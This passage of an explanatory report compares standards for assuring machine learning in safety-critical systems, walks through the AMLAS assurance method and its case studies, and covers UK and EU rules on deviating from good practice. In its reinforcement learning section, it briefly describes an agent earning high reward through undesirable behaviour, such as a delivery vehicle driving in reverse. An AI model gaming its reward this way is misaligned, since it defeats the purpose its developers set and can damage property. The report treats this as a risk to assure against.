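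The objectives fall under six headings, which the working group calls projections. "Experience" concerns the data, "task" the required performance, and "algorithm" the choice of model. "Software" and "hardware" concern the computing systems that train and run the model. "Adaptation" covers changes after first use, including online learning and nightly updates to a whole fleet. Most of the other documents exclude learning of this kind. Alexander and colleagues regard their objectives as necessary but not sufficient for a compelling safety argument, because the 2019 edition deals only with individual computations and leaves the wider system for later.

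### Standards for the European AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law. In general terms, it requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risk, govern their data, keep technical documentation and arrange human oversight. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing harmonised standards to supply the detail, and a provider who follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

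The standards have taken longer than the legislators planned. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the high-risk rules should start only after it had confirmed that standards or other means of compliance were available. Mandarà and Gogni report in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the European Parliament accepted a delay but objected to tying it to a Commission decision. The Council gave the amended law final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Developers have more time, but the standards may still be incomplete when the duties begin.

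### The documents compared

| Document | Status in late 2026 | What a developer produces | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TR 5469 | Published 2024; informative | Nothing compulsory | Learning in operation, unless the AI cannot affect safety |
| TS 22440 | Draft; voluntary once published | Evidence against its requirements, alongside a functional safety standard | Same scope as TR 5469 |
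| PAS 8800 | Published 2024; voluntary | Safety requirements, input space definition, data and design records | Components without an AI model |
| UL 4600 | Published; voluntary | A safety case | Products that rely on a human driver |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft, due 31 December 2026; voluntary | Evidence for each ML constituent, scaled to safety effect | Adaptive models, all but supervised learning, levels A and B |
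| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published 2024; advisory, but applied to individual projects | Evidence on data, performance, generalisation and explainability | Level 3 systems; reinforcement learning |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules | Evidence on AI assurance, human factors and ethics | Reinforcement learning, hybrid and generative AI |
| Medical device principles | Published; advisory | No fixed set of documents | No technique |
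| JSP 936 | Published 2024; binding within UK defence | Evidence of dependability, including ethical risk | No technique |
| Safety Critical Systems Club objectives | Published; advisory | Evidence for each objective | Staff competence and organisational matters |
| AI Act harmonised standards | In preparation; voluntary | Evidence that the system meets the Act | Depends on the final texts |

### Where they agree

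All of these bodies want developers to say where and for what purpose they will use the system. EASA calls this the operational domain, PAS 8800 defines an input space, and the medical principles refer to intended use. These terms differ slightly. An operational domain describes the world around the system, while an input space describes what reaches the model. The truck's team needs to describe both the operational domain ("daylight, on this site, at up to 15 km/h") and the input space, which includes frames with low sun in the lens.

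There is similar agreement that data need their own requirements. EASA expects developers to define completeness, accuracy and correct labelling, then check the data against those definitions. PAS 8800 devotes a clause to data, and Alexander and colleagues ask whether the data represent what the system will meet in use. Before collecting pictures, the truck's team would have to decide how many should show crouching people, how many should be taken through wet lenses, and how many should be taken on winter afternoons.

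Guidance from several industries also includes independent test data, but "independent" can mean different things. The medical principles separate the training set from the test set. Alexander and colleagues add a third set, verification data, for assurance work that is independent of the development team. Under the weaker reading, the truck's developers could test their own model on pictures they had set aside. Under the stronger reading, somebody else would hold the pictures, which also addresses the temptation to adjust the model until it passes.

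Developers must also monitor a system in service and control changes to it. EASA asks how an operator will detect falling performance, data drift and misuse. It requires a record linking each model version to its data and training run, and, if the onboard computer changes, an analysis of which earlier evidence still holds. The IET wants configuration management to cover data and algorithms as well as hardware and software.

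Other industries have produced much the same list. *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), from the ship classification company Bureau Veritas, has sections on operational context, risk, data quality, evaluation, monitoring and maintenance. A UN document on vehicle regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs reposted, lists poorly defined use, shifting data, insufficient test coverage and drift among the main risks of AI.

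Some of this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the documents were not produced independently. EASA based its proposed rules on its own Concept Paper, TR 5469 and TS 22440 come from the same line of work, and aviation authorities contributed to ED-324. But medical device regulators and companies that classify ships have different histories and try to prevent different kinds of accidents, so when they recommend the same practices as aircraft engineers, a team has good reason to think the practices are more than one industry's habit.

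The documents also generally keep existing standards for the conventional parts of a system. ED-324 relies on the existing standards for aircraft systems, and under TR 5469, developers should use IEC 61508 wherever it applies. Alexander and colleagues find that existing standards already deal adequately with many software and hardware concerns. The truck's team must still meet the existing standards for its brakes, wiring and controller, even though the camera model is new.

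### Where they differ

#### Numerical targets

None of the documents gives an acceptable miss rate for a person detector. UL 4600 sets no pass mark, and PAS 8800 has developers set their own thresholds. ED-324 treats ML safety as performance against thresholds, but takes them from the particular system's requirements.

EASA comes closest to asking for a specific kind of number. It calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model is likely to perform on new inputs than it did in testing. In another invented test, the truck's model misses 10 people in 10,000 independent encounters, a miss rate of 0.1%. Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose result from statistics, gives 95% confidence that the true miss rate *p* is at most

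p ≤ 0.001 + √(ln 20 / 20,000) ≈ 0.013,

or 1.3%. An exact binomial calculation, which is better suited to rare failures, gives about 0.17% from the same test. The choice of method changes the result nearly eightfold. Both methods also assume that the test encounters come from the same distribution as those on the site, which the team would have to justify separately. EASA funded research into practical ways to demonstrate such bounds, but a bound still does not tell the team what miss rate to accept.

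#### Explainability

EASA gives explainability more weight than most of the other bodies. It requires explanations to be understandable, relevant and timely, and it expects additional safety measures where nobody can fully explain a model's internal logic. TR 5469 treats lack of transparency as one risk factor among several. ED-324 leaves human factors to a separate report, so it is unlikely to give much guidance on what a pilot should see.

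The right amount of explanation depends on what the person receiving it can do with it. An engineer investigating why the truck missed a worker would benefit from knowing which parts of the image influenced the model, but the driver gains little from a heat map in the second before an automatic stop. EASA allows for this by matching the level of explanation to the context, which makes its requirement more reasonable but harder to apply consistently.

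#### Learning in operation

TR 5469, ED-324 and the FAA's early approvals all limit safety-related uses to models that have stopped learning, and EASA started from the same position. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI. ED-324's committee defends the restriction on practical grounds, saying that a frozen model is software once deployed, so engineers can qualify or reject it.

The medical principles and the Safety Critical Systems Club's guidance give models more room to keep learning. A hospital may have good reasons to update a model as its patients change, and a frozen model can become less accurate while still approved. But allowing a model to learn does not provide a method for assuring each new state it reaches. These documents say that developers should control the risk, and the team would still have to show how.

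#### How rigour scales with risk

The bodies agree that greater risk calls for more evidence, but they measure risk differently. TR 5469 looks at how the AI can affect a safety function and whether existing methods suit the technology. ED-324 starts from the consequences of failure. EASA considers both the safety risk and how much the system does without a person, and it allows less scrutiny of tools whose output someone independently verifies in full.

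These schemes could lead to opposite decisions about the same model. TR 5469 would let the truck's team proceed at level A1 if they could argue that the model was Class II and meet a suitable set of requirements. In aviation, a function whose failure could kill one or a few people would often be at level B, where developers could not use ED-324.

TR 5469 and EASA's guidance also give different credit for protection elsewhere in the system. If a laser scanner provided all the safety the truck needed and the camera only reduced the risk further, TR 5469 could place the camera model at level C. EASA would not lower a model's assurance level just because it was part of a larger system. A team that adds separate protection therefore has to check how its chosen guidance credits that protection before planning to do less work on the model.

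### What a team can treat as accepted

A team in any of these industries can treat the following practices as widely accepted:

- defining the operating domain and intended use
- writing requirements for data and checking the data against them
- testing on data that played no part in training
- monitoring the system in service
- controlling versions and assessing the effect of changes
- applying existing standards to the conventional parts

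A frozen model is also the normal starting point where a failure could injure somebody, although there is less agreement about whether developers should ever let the model change later. A team that leaves out any of the six listed practices will find it hard to defend the omission by arguing that the profession is still undecided. Following all six does not prove that a system is safe, and in Britain the regulator still decides which of them count as relevant good practice.

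TR 5469's classes and usage levels are still one committee's scheme. The ML constituent and the ceiling at level C are still proposals in a draft, and EASA's demands for generalisation bounds and explanations have not yet become general rules. The six projections are the Safety Critical Systems Club's way of organising the subject. The truck's team could borrow any of these, but it would need to justify the choice in its safety case. The team could hold back a set of test pictures without having to justify doing so, and then spend its effort on the harder question of how many misses are acceptable.

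## AMLAS, a worked-out assurance method

Most official guidance only outlines the steps for deciding how many misses are acceptable and showing that a model stays within that limit. AMLAS, the University of York's method, is the fullest public account of those steps. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divided the work into six stages. In their 2025 journal paper, Paterson and colleagues revised the last stage and followed one example through all six. A team works through the stages while it develops the model, and returns to an earlier stage when a later one exposes a problem.

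Teams use AMLAS to produce a safety case for the ML component. They draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of diagram symbols for claims, evidence, context, assumptions and justifications. For each stage, AMLAS supplies a pattern, an argument with blanks for the team to fill in and slots for the team's documents.

| Stage | Inputs | Activity | Main documents | Claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
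| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, environment and component | Allocate safety requirements to the component | Allocated requirements | The component meets them in the defined environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | Allocated requirements; system and environment descriptions | Translate them into requirements on the model and validate the translation | ML safety requirements; validation results | The translation is valid and the model satisfies it |
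| 3. Data | ML safety requirements | Set data requirements, then collect and check the data | Data requirements and their justification; data generation log; validation results | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Model learning | ML safety requirements; development and internal test data | Train candidate models, test them and select one | Development log; internal test results | The model's development is sufficient |
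| 5. Verification | ML safety requirements; verification data; the model | Test the model independently of its developers, with formal proof where feasible | Verification log and results | The model meets each ML safety requirement on new inputs |
| 6. Deployment | The model; descriptions of the system, environment and target platform | Check assumptions, test the integrated component and arrange monitoring | Deployment assumptions log; integration test results | The deployed component still meets its allocated requirements |

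### Scoping

The example in the 2025 paper is a hypothetical object detector that would find stop signs for a self-driving car.

The hazard is that the car misses a stop sign and drives into a junction. The team first decides how many missed signs would be acceptable per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparing the car with a careful and competent human driver. Then it estimates how many signs the car will pass in that distance. For illustration, if the limit were one miss and the car passed 500 signs, the acceptable chance of missing any one sign would be 0.2%.

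The camera records each sign in many frames, so the team also has to work out how many of them the detector must get right. This depends on the frame rate and on how the car's decision software combines the results. Top speed and worst-case braking determine how far away detection has to start. From this analysis, Paterson and colleagues arrive at three safety requirements:

- **SR1:** The detector finds any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres.
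- **SR2:** The probability of reporting a stop sign that does not exist is below 1% in each frame.
- **SR3:** The detector places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

These figures can be judged only together with the rest of the car. At 30 frames per second, a false alarm rate of 1% would produce a false stop sign detection about every three seconds, so the decision software must wait for detections in several frames before it brakes. SR1 also has to apply to each sign separately, because the detector could average 95% over all signs and still never find one sign in twenty.

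Hawkins and colleagues allow a team to set less demanding requirements for the model where other components provide redundancy or a person supervises it. The team must then account for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. For the invented truck, the team would decide at this stage how far the driver's supervision justifies relaxing the model's requirements.

### Safety requirements for the model

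SR1 to SR3 would apply equally to a detector that used no ML. In the second stage, the team turns them into quantities that developers can measure on a model. Metres on the road, for example, become positions in an image. Developers usually score a predicted box by its "intersection over union" with the box that a human annotator drew:

IoU = area of overlap ÷ total area covered by the two boxes.

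Paterson and colleagues combine missed signs, false alarms and poor location into a single score called mean average precision (mAP). Their first model requirement, MLR1, sets a minimum mAP of 0.90 for stop signs. The second, MLR2, requires the model to maintain that minimum across a range of conditions, with four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

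The team has to show that 0.90 is high enough to satisfy SR1 to SR3. For a single type of object, mAP is the area under a graph of precision (the share of reported signs that are real) against recall (the share of real signs that the detector reports). A detector that finds the sign in 90% of frames with no false alarms, and misses it in the rest, scores 0.90, so it meets MLR1 but fails SR1. A better requirement would also set a minimum recall. Hawkins and colleagues say that requirements should relate to safety-related outputs and not just be generic performance measures. Their pedestrian example does this more directly by requiring a position error of at most five pixels and an accuracy of at least 0.93 in identifying people.

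Teams can validate the translated requirements through expert review or simulation. In a simulation, they build a system whose detector meets the requirements and check whether the system behaves safely. If the simulated car still runs stop signs, the team learns that the requirements are wrong before training anything.

### Data

Training data do much of the work of a specification, so AMLAS has the team write requirements for them under four headings. The example has five:

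| Property | Requirement | What the example's team did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | DR1: images represent those from the vehicle's camera | Used another camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| Relevance | DR2: all road signs are ones found on UK roads | Started with images from Germany and removed those with irrelevant signs |
| Accuracy | DR3: each box contains the entire stop sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained the labelling staff and checked a random sample |
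| Balance | DR4: every sign in the Highway Code has the same number of samples | Merged rare wildlife signs into one class and used fewer speed signs |
| Completeness | DR5: samples cover every viable combination of the conditions in MLR2 | Found too little heavy rain and added synthetic images |

Heavy rain is an example of how the stages connect. A missed stop sign is a hazard, so SR1 limits misses. Rain can cause misses, so MLR2 requires the model to keep its score in heavy rain. DR5 therefore requires pictures of heavy rain, and the team counts them and finds too few. Without these links, a developer might still have noticed the shortage but would have had no particular reason to delay training.

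The conditions in MLR2 have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, although some may not be viable. Hawkins and colleagues give another example with 16,856. They accept that complete coverage is impossible for most practical systems and ask the team to identify what is missing and explain why the gap is tolerable. The team also needs to justify using synthetic rain, because a simulator may leave out effects that interfere with a real camera.

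Labels can matter as much as images. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the model's errors fell by 30% when developers changed only how three specialists settled on the labels, from a majority vote to adjudication.

The team divides its data into three sets. Developers train and tune models on the development data and use the internal test data to decide whether a model is ready for release. They never see the third set, the verification data.

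### Model learning

In the fourth stage, developers train candidate models and record their decisions in a development log. The example's team chooses YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, because others have used it successfully for driving. To save computing time, the team starts from a network previously used in an autonomous truck. They justify this in the log on the grounds that the truck and the car are likely to encounter similar features on the road.

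Several candidate models satisfy the requirements on the internal test data. Some miss fewer signs and others raise fewer false alarms. The team plots both error rates and rules out any model that does worse than another on both. To choose among the rest, the team has to judge how the effect of a missed frame on the car compares with that of a false alarm.

If no candidate model passes, developers go back to the data or the requirements. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model that does badly in bright sunlight. Its developers collect more pictures taken in those conditions and train again.

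### Verification

Until this stage, the developers have evaluated their own work. People who are sufficiently independent of them now test the selected model on the verification data, with at least one verification activity for each ML safety requirement. They look for realistic conditions that could make the model fail, such as fog combined with a partly hidden sign in poor light.

Verification data are deliberately chosen to include a larger share of difficult cases than occurs on the road, so the miss rate from this test does not estimate the miss rate in actual driving. To estimate that rate, the team would have to weight each condition by how often it occurs, as with rain at dusk in the example of the invented truck.

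Fog is a particular problem for the example's camera. The verifiers use DeepCert, a tool that adds fog of increasing strength ε to each picture, to find the level at which the model no longer meets MLR1. In an illustrative graph, mAP drops below 0.90 once ε exceeds 0.5. If normal fog is weaker than this level, the team can argue that the model is robust enough. It would still need to show what 0.5 means in metres of visibility, since Hawkins and colleagues consider a formal result useful only when somebody can relate it to real conditions.

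### Deployment

A model that passes verification on a development computer may behave differently in a vehicle. The car in the example needs a lighter software library, which stores the model's weights at lower resolution. The team therefore repeats the verification on the car's hardware to check that SR1 to SR3 still hold.

The deployment log lists the assumptions that the earlier evidence depends on, such as the type of camera and the range of inputs, and monitors check them in service. Hawkins and colleagues also require the system to remain acceptably safe when the model makes errors that its developers predicted. In one of their examples, a pedestrian detector is right in only 80% of frames, so the system uses the majority result over several frames. If the errors were independent, a vote over five frames would reduce the error rate from 20% to about 6%. But consecutive frames are nearly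 identical, and a model that misses a crouching worker in one will probably miss him in the next four.

Monitoring can also show that the original hazard analysis was incomplete. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for prostate cancer diagnosis that correctly identified cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. Nobody had listed this hazard during design. It was discovered during deployment, and the team had to return to the hazard analysis behind stage one.

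### Reasons instead of prescribed techniques

The 2021 AMLAS guidance requires a team to record its justification for key decisions during training, any mismatch between its data and its data requirements, and the translation of a requirement into a formal property. The team may choose its own type of model, test set size and acceptable miss rate. How independent the verifiers must be depends on how critical the model is, and may mean separate data, separate people or a separate organisation.

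Paterson and colleagues defend this approach on the grounds that ML has no established safety practice and that designs vary considerably. A fixed list of techniques would suit some systems badly. Written reasons let an assessor disagree with a particular decision. A reviewer of the stop-sign detector could ask for evidence that the two cameras are comparable, or ask why a truck's network was a good starting point. The team can also use these records later if it has to justify departing from a standard.

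A team can fill every slot in the AMLAS argument with weak reasons. To justify label accuracy, it could say only that staff received training, or it could report an error rate measured by a second group of annotators. AMLAS allows either and leaves the team and its assessor to decide whether it is enough. Two competent teams could therefore follow the whole method and end up with very different safety margins. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements, justify data requirements from a safety perspective, and check that the evidence remains valid throughout a system's life.

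### What users have reported

The most useful test of AMLAS for the invented truck's team is SMIRK, an automatic emergency brake for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK's ML component and published both the software and the safety case. They believe this was the first comprehensive use of the method independent of its creators. The process required 34 items of evidence, and the safety case was large even though they had kept the operating domain minimal.

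Borg and colleagues draw three main lessons. Simulator data limit the validity of negative examples, the images from which a model learns what is not a pedestrian. Object detection measures are unintuitive, so teams need internal training in them. The formula for ranking candidate models encodes essential trade-offs, so the whole project team has to agree on it. All three lessons concern the points where AMLAS leaves most to judgement. Borg and colleagues claim sufficient evidence for the ML in SMIRK, but only for a simulated vehicle.

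A team applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* explains that the team chose AMLAS because it was modular and iterative, which suits a complex clinical setting. According to Paterson and colleagues, the first two stages were a significant challenge. Clinicians, ML developers and safety engineers had to work out together what counted as unsafe treatment and how the model could contribute to it.

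England's National Health Service has published a supplement, *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023. It recommends involving clinicians in scoping, requirements, data validation and integration testing. High accuracy on typical cases can hide poor performance on rare conditions, so manufacturers should justify each metric they choose. The supplement warns manufacturers not to assume that a hospital's historical records are unbiased. It adds a requirement on data drift, and calls for the manufacturer and the hospital to agree who will monitor the model and who will manage changes to it.

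The main aerospace example is a satellite system that detects wildfires. Its safety case covered two hazards, missing a real emergency and reporting a false one. The space company Craft Prospect says AMLAS helped it understand how to assure ML on small satellites, and that it first applied the method to a simulated wildfire mission. This testimonial appears on York's own page promoting the method, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Paterson and colleagues cite no worked application in defence.

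### What AMLAS does not cover

AMLAS covers the ML component. It takes the system safety requirements as given, and their correctness is an explicit assumption in the argument. A hazard that the analysis missed, such as the crouching workers in the truck example, could therefore remain after all six stages. York has a companion method, SACE, for whole autonomous systems, and Paterson and colleagues say teams must combine AMLAS with guidance of this kind.

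There is also little evidence that following AMLAS makes systems safer. York's promotional page describes the method as validated and says it provides assurance that a system "will perform safely and as expected". The journal paper reports only "some evidence of applicability", mostly for supervised learning, and says that further case studies will provide qualitative insights. It contains no accident data and no comparison with teams that didn't use AMLAS. The published cases show that skilled people can carry out the process and that it makes them confront hard questions early. Those are good reasons to use AMLAS, but they don't show that it reduces accidents.

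### Reinforcement learning and larger models

York designed AMLAS mainly for supervised models that finish learning before deployment. The AI Clinician was already an exception, because it uses reinforcement learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, an adaptation of the method for reinforcement learning.

A reinforcement learning model, or agent, learns from a reward signal and has no fixed set of labelled examples to inspect. So in stage three, the team writes a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan in place of the three data sets. The four data properties still apply, but mainly to the simulator, which must reproduce the real dynamics accurately and cover the operating environment. The development log must include the reward function, because an agent can earn a high reward through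 undesirable behaviour. For example, a delivery vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse and damage its load.

Imrie and colleagues tried this on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a destination before its energy ran out, limit its time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle.

| Requirement | Internal test, 1,000 trials | Verification, 500 random trials | Verification, 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
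| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 on average | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average |
| Collide in no more than 10% of missions | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the random trials but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to stage three. The developers' tests had not revealed the problem, which supports AMLAS's requirement that a separate team look for difficult cases.

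The tests don't firmly establish that the system meets either requirement. With 500 trials, a success rate of 60.8% has a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 65%, so the true rate could be below the required 60%. The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones on every mission, but the reported result is an average of 15.51 steps, and many missions could still have exceeded 20. As printed, the formal properties also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so the first property requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results suggest that the error is only in the text, but a reviewer checking the justification for each formal property should catch it.

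Large language models are outside the main scope of AMLAS, and Paterson and colleagues do not name them in their plans for extending it. Related work elsewhere includes *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which covers driving systems built on models that combine vision, language and action. The paper cites the earlier York patterns from which AMLAS developed.

The third and fourth stages would be hard to apply to such models. They require the team to describe its training data and explain how it trained the model, but a company that adapts another firm's large model usually can't do either for the original training. The stop-sign example has a small version of this problem because its network began with weights from an autonomous truck, though its team could ask the truck's developers what pictures they had used.

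## What the rules ask of those who deviate

A deviation is a decision not to follow all or part of a recommended or required practice. A team working with ML can hardly avoid one, because some established methods, such as tracing requirements into code, do not work on a trained model. Most regimes allow deviations but require the developer to show that the alternative is good enough. They differ in whom the developer must convince and whether this must happen before anyone uses the system.

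### Gross disproportion in British law

Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", the phrase behind the ALARP test. On the usual interpretation, a firm may refuse a precaution only if the sacrifice, whether in money, time or trouble, is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This interpretation comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. Under ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for nuclear inspectors last revised in October 2025, inspectors do not consider whether the firm can afford the measure.

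The law does not fix how much disproportion is "gross". At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers. For risks to the public he suggested about two where the risk is low and about ten where it is higher.

Suppose, with invented figures, that adding a thermal camera to the truck would cut the yearly chance of its killing a worker from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 10,000. That is a reduction of 0.0004 a year. If the truck lasts ten years and the firm values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is

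0.0004 × 10 × £2,000,000 = £8,000.

A thermal camera costing £20,000 over the same period would cost 2.5 times the benefit. This is within Locke's factor of three, so the firm should fit the camera. At £40,000 the ratio is five, and the firm has a case for refusing. But that case depends on the estimate of risk, because the ratio falls back to 2.5 if the camera would prevent twice as many deaths as estimated. An error of that size is quite possible for an ML component, since there is no agreed way to estimate its failure rate in use. ONR accepts calculations like this as part of an argument but not as the whole of it, and expects firms to test how sensitive the answer is to uncertain inputs.

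Lawyers disagree about whether the factor belongs in the test. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* cites *Baker v Quantum* (2011), in which Lord Mance, in the Supreme Court, called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. A government-commissioned review of nuclear regulation recommended in November 2025 that the law should require only what is proportionate, a change that might let the firm refuse the £20,000 camera. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers instead promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for nuclear employers, after a consultation, and to finalise any changes before the end of 2026. The existing test applies until then.

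If HSE prosecutes the truck's operator after an accident, it has to show that the firm exposed people to a material risk. Section 40 of the 1974 Act then shifts the burden of proof to the firm, which is unusual in criminal law. The firm must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. A firm that never considered a thermal camera would struggle to prove that fitting one was not reasonably practicable.

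### The status of relevant good practice

Following relevant good practice (RGP) makes that proof easier, but ONR states that RGP "has no legal basis" and that no law requires a firm to apply it. A firm may choose another approach if it reduces the risk to ALARP. ONR may then ask for evidence that the approach reduces risk as much as RGP would, and it does not usually accept less protection than current RGP provides.

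The courts ultimately decide whether a firm has met its duty, though a regulator's view of RGP is likely to persuade them. ONR ranks sources of RGP by the weight they would probably carry in court. Approved Codes of Practice come first, followed by published regulatory guidance, other written sources such as international standards, and finally unwritten industry practice. A team can therefore justify departing from a standards committee's document more easily than departing from an approved code.

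Officials have spent much of the past year correcting the belief that RGP is compulsory. The government-commissioned *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, led by the economist John Fingleton, found that designers and operators commonly read ONR's guidance as a list of requirements. Some even called RGP "regulatory good practice" instead of "relevant good practice". Many thought that following the guidance exactly was the easiest way to get approval, and others lacked the expertise to argue for anything else.

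One of the review's cases concerns the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE submitted for assessment in Britain. Some inspectors objected to the arrangements for lifting loads around its spent fuel pool and cited a 30 cm lift limit from Sizewell B, a plant of a fundamentally different design. One alternative they raised needed a 230-metre ramp structure. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after considerable delay and expense. The lift limit was good practice at Sizewell B but, on Fingleton's account, was not relevant to the new reactor. Fingleton does not publish the evidence behind the case studies, and the government had asked for reforms that would speed up construction, so the inspectors might give a different account.

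The corrections followed quickly. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), drawn up by ministries, regulators and the nuclear industry, confirms that firms are free to choose an alternative to RGP. ONR's *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026) repeats that "multiple valid methods may exist". According to Nuclear Engineering International, ONR also set up a policy team to clear up misunderstandings of RGP through workshops for inspectors and industry. In March 2026 the UK government added that operators are responsible for identifying the RGP that applies to them, including practice from other high-hazard industries. ONR has since issued a policy on RGP, which, according to *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026), stresses that RGP is a regulatory concept and is not prescribed by law.

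The UK government's *10th CNS UK national report*, written for the Convention on Nuclear Safety, still says that licensees "must demonstrate that they are meeting relevant good practice". An operator who read only that sentence would reasonably conclude that meeting it was mandatory.

The Prime Minister's November 2025 steer to the nuclear sector could mislead in the opposite direction. In it, the UK government tells firms and regulators to record their judgement and move on where further mitigation offers only marginal benefit. But a marginal benefit does not settle the legal question, because a cheap measure can be reasonably practicable even if it removes little risk. An ML team also needs a credible estimate of the remaining risk before it can call a benefit marginal.

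These statements concern nuclear sites. The UK government says it has not assessed whether its principles suit regulators in other sectors. HSE would normally regulate the invented truck, so the truck's operator could not rely on ONR's policies, although the duty under the 1974 Act is the same.

### When no relevant good practice exists

Like HSE, ONR expects a firm with a novel risk to argue from first principles for whatever existing RGP does not cover. The firm lists its options, including partial measures and combinations, and considers the safest first. It chooses the safest option that is reasonably practicable and documents why it rejected the others. ONR calls this "optioneering" and expects it to be more rigorous where RGP is missing. It discourages firms from mixing standards when one authoritative standard covers the whole case, but accepts that a combination may be justified when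 none does.

The truck's team would therefore consider the people on the roadway before it discussed the camera. ONR prefers eliminating a hazard to reducing it, and reducing it to controlling it. A separate footpath would remove most of the encounters. Lowering the truck's top speed from 15 to 8 km/h would cut its energy in a collision by more than 70%. Before relying on a model to detect people, the team would have to adopt these measures or explain why they were not reasonably practicable. It would also have to count any risk that the new brake introduced, such as a sudden stop for a shadow, because ONR asks firms to consider the spurious activation of safety measures.

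Greater uncertainty calls for more precaution. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a consultation draft, asks firms to identify what they are unsure of and to apply enough conservatism to support their safety claims. Where the risk is uncertain, inspectors may focus on how much harm the hazard could do instead of its estimated likelihood. The draft allows firms to depart from ONR's principles if they achieve equivalent safety outcomes, and inspectors should judge these alternative approaches on their merits. The final version is expected in December 2026, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026).

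ONR has applied the same reasoning to AI. It accepts a temporary increase in uncertainty but expects the firm to keep the risk demonstrably tolerable and ALARP throughout. Extra protective measures may be appropriate during commissioning and early operation. A firm that lacks recognised methods therefore still has to meet the ALARP duty, and may need more physical protection to do so while it learns.

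### Presumption of conformity in the EU

Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that complies with a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption applies only once the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, so even a widely respected ISO document gives no presumption without that reference.

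A provider may ignore a harmonised standard, but must then show directly that the system meets the Act. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include a detailed description of the solutions the provider adopted instead. If the Commission has issued "common specifications", its own substitute for missing standards, Article 41 requires a provider who does not follow them to justify its alternative as at least equivalent.

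Deviating can also change who checks the system. For most uses that the Act lists as high-risk in their own right, such as recruitment, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. For biometric systems, Article 43 as adopted in 2024 lets providers choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Other providers must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

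The rules for general-purpose models are different. These are models that can perform a wide range of tasks, and the Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable, which it calls models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Article 55(2) offers three ways to show this:

- The provider may rely on an approved code of practice until a harmonised standard exists.
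- Once a standard exists, complying with it gives a presumption of conformity for the duties it covers.
- A provider who does neither must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

The third option is loosely drafted. It applies to providers who do not adhere to a code "or" do not comply with a standard, which could cover a company that follows the code before any standard exists. Recital 117 supports the more sensible reading, that a provider needs alternative means of compliance if codes and standards are unavailable or if it chooses not to rely on them.

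The Act does not define "adequate". The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a provider that has not signed the code could compare its measures with the code's in a gap analysis, and warn that such a provider may receive more requests for information. In practice the code becomes the benchmark even for companies that reject it. Meta, which declined to sign in July 2025, still has to meet the legal duties. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

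### Means of compliance in aviation

Aviation authorities separate a rule from the ways of showing that an aircraft or operator complies with it. EASA publishes "acceptable means of compliance" alongside its rules. These are not binding, but anyone who follows them can expect the authority to accept the result. Under the EU's air operations rules, an airline that wants to use an alternative must give its authority a full description of it and an assessment showing that it satisfies the rule, and must get approval before using it. The FAA similarly recognises DO-178C as an acceptable way, but not the only way, to gain approval for airborne software.

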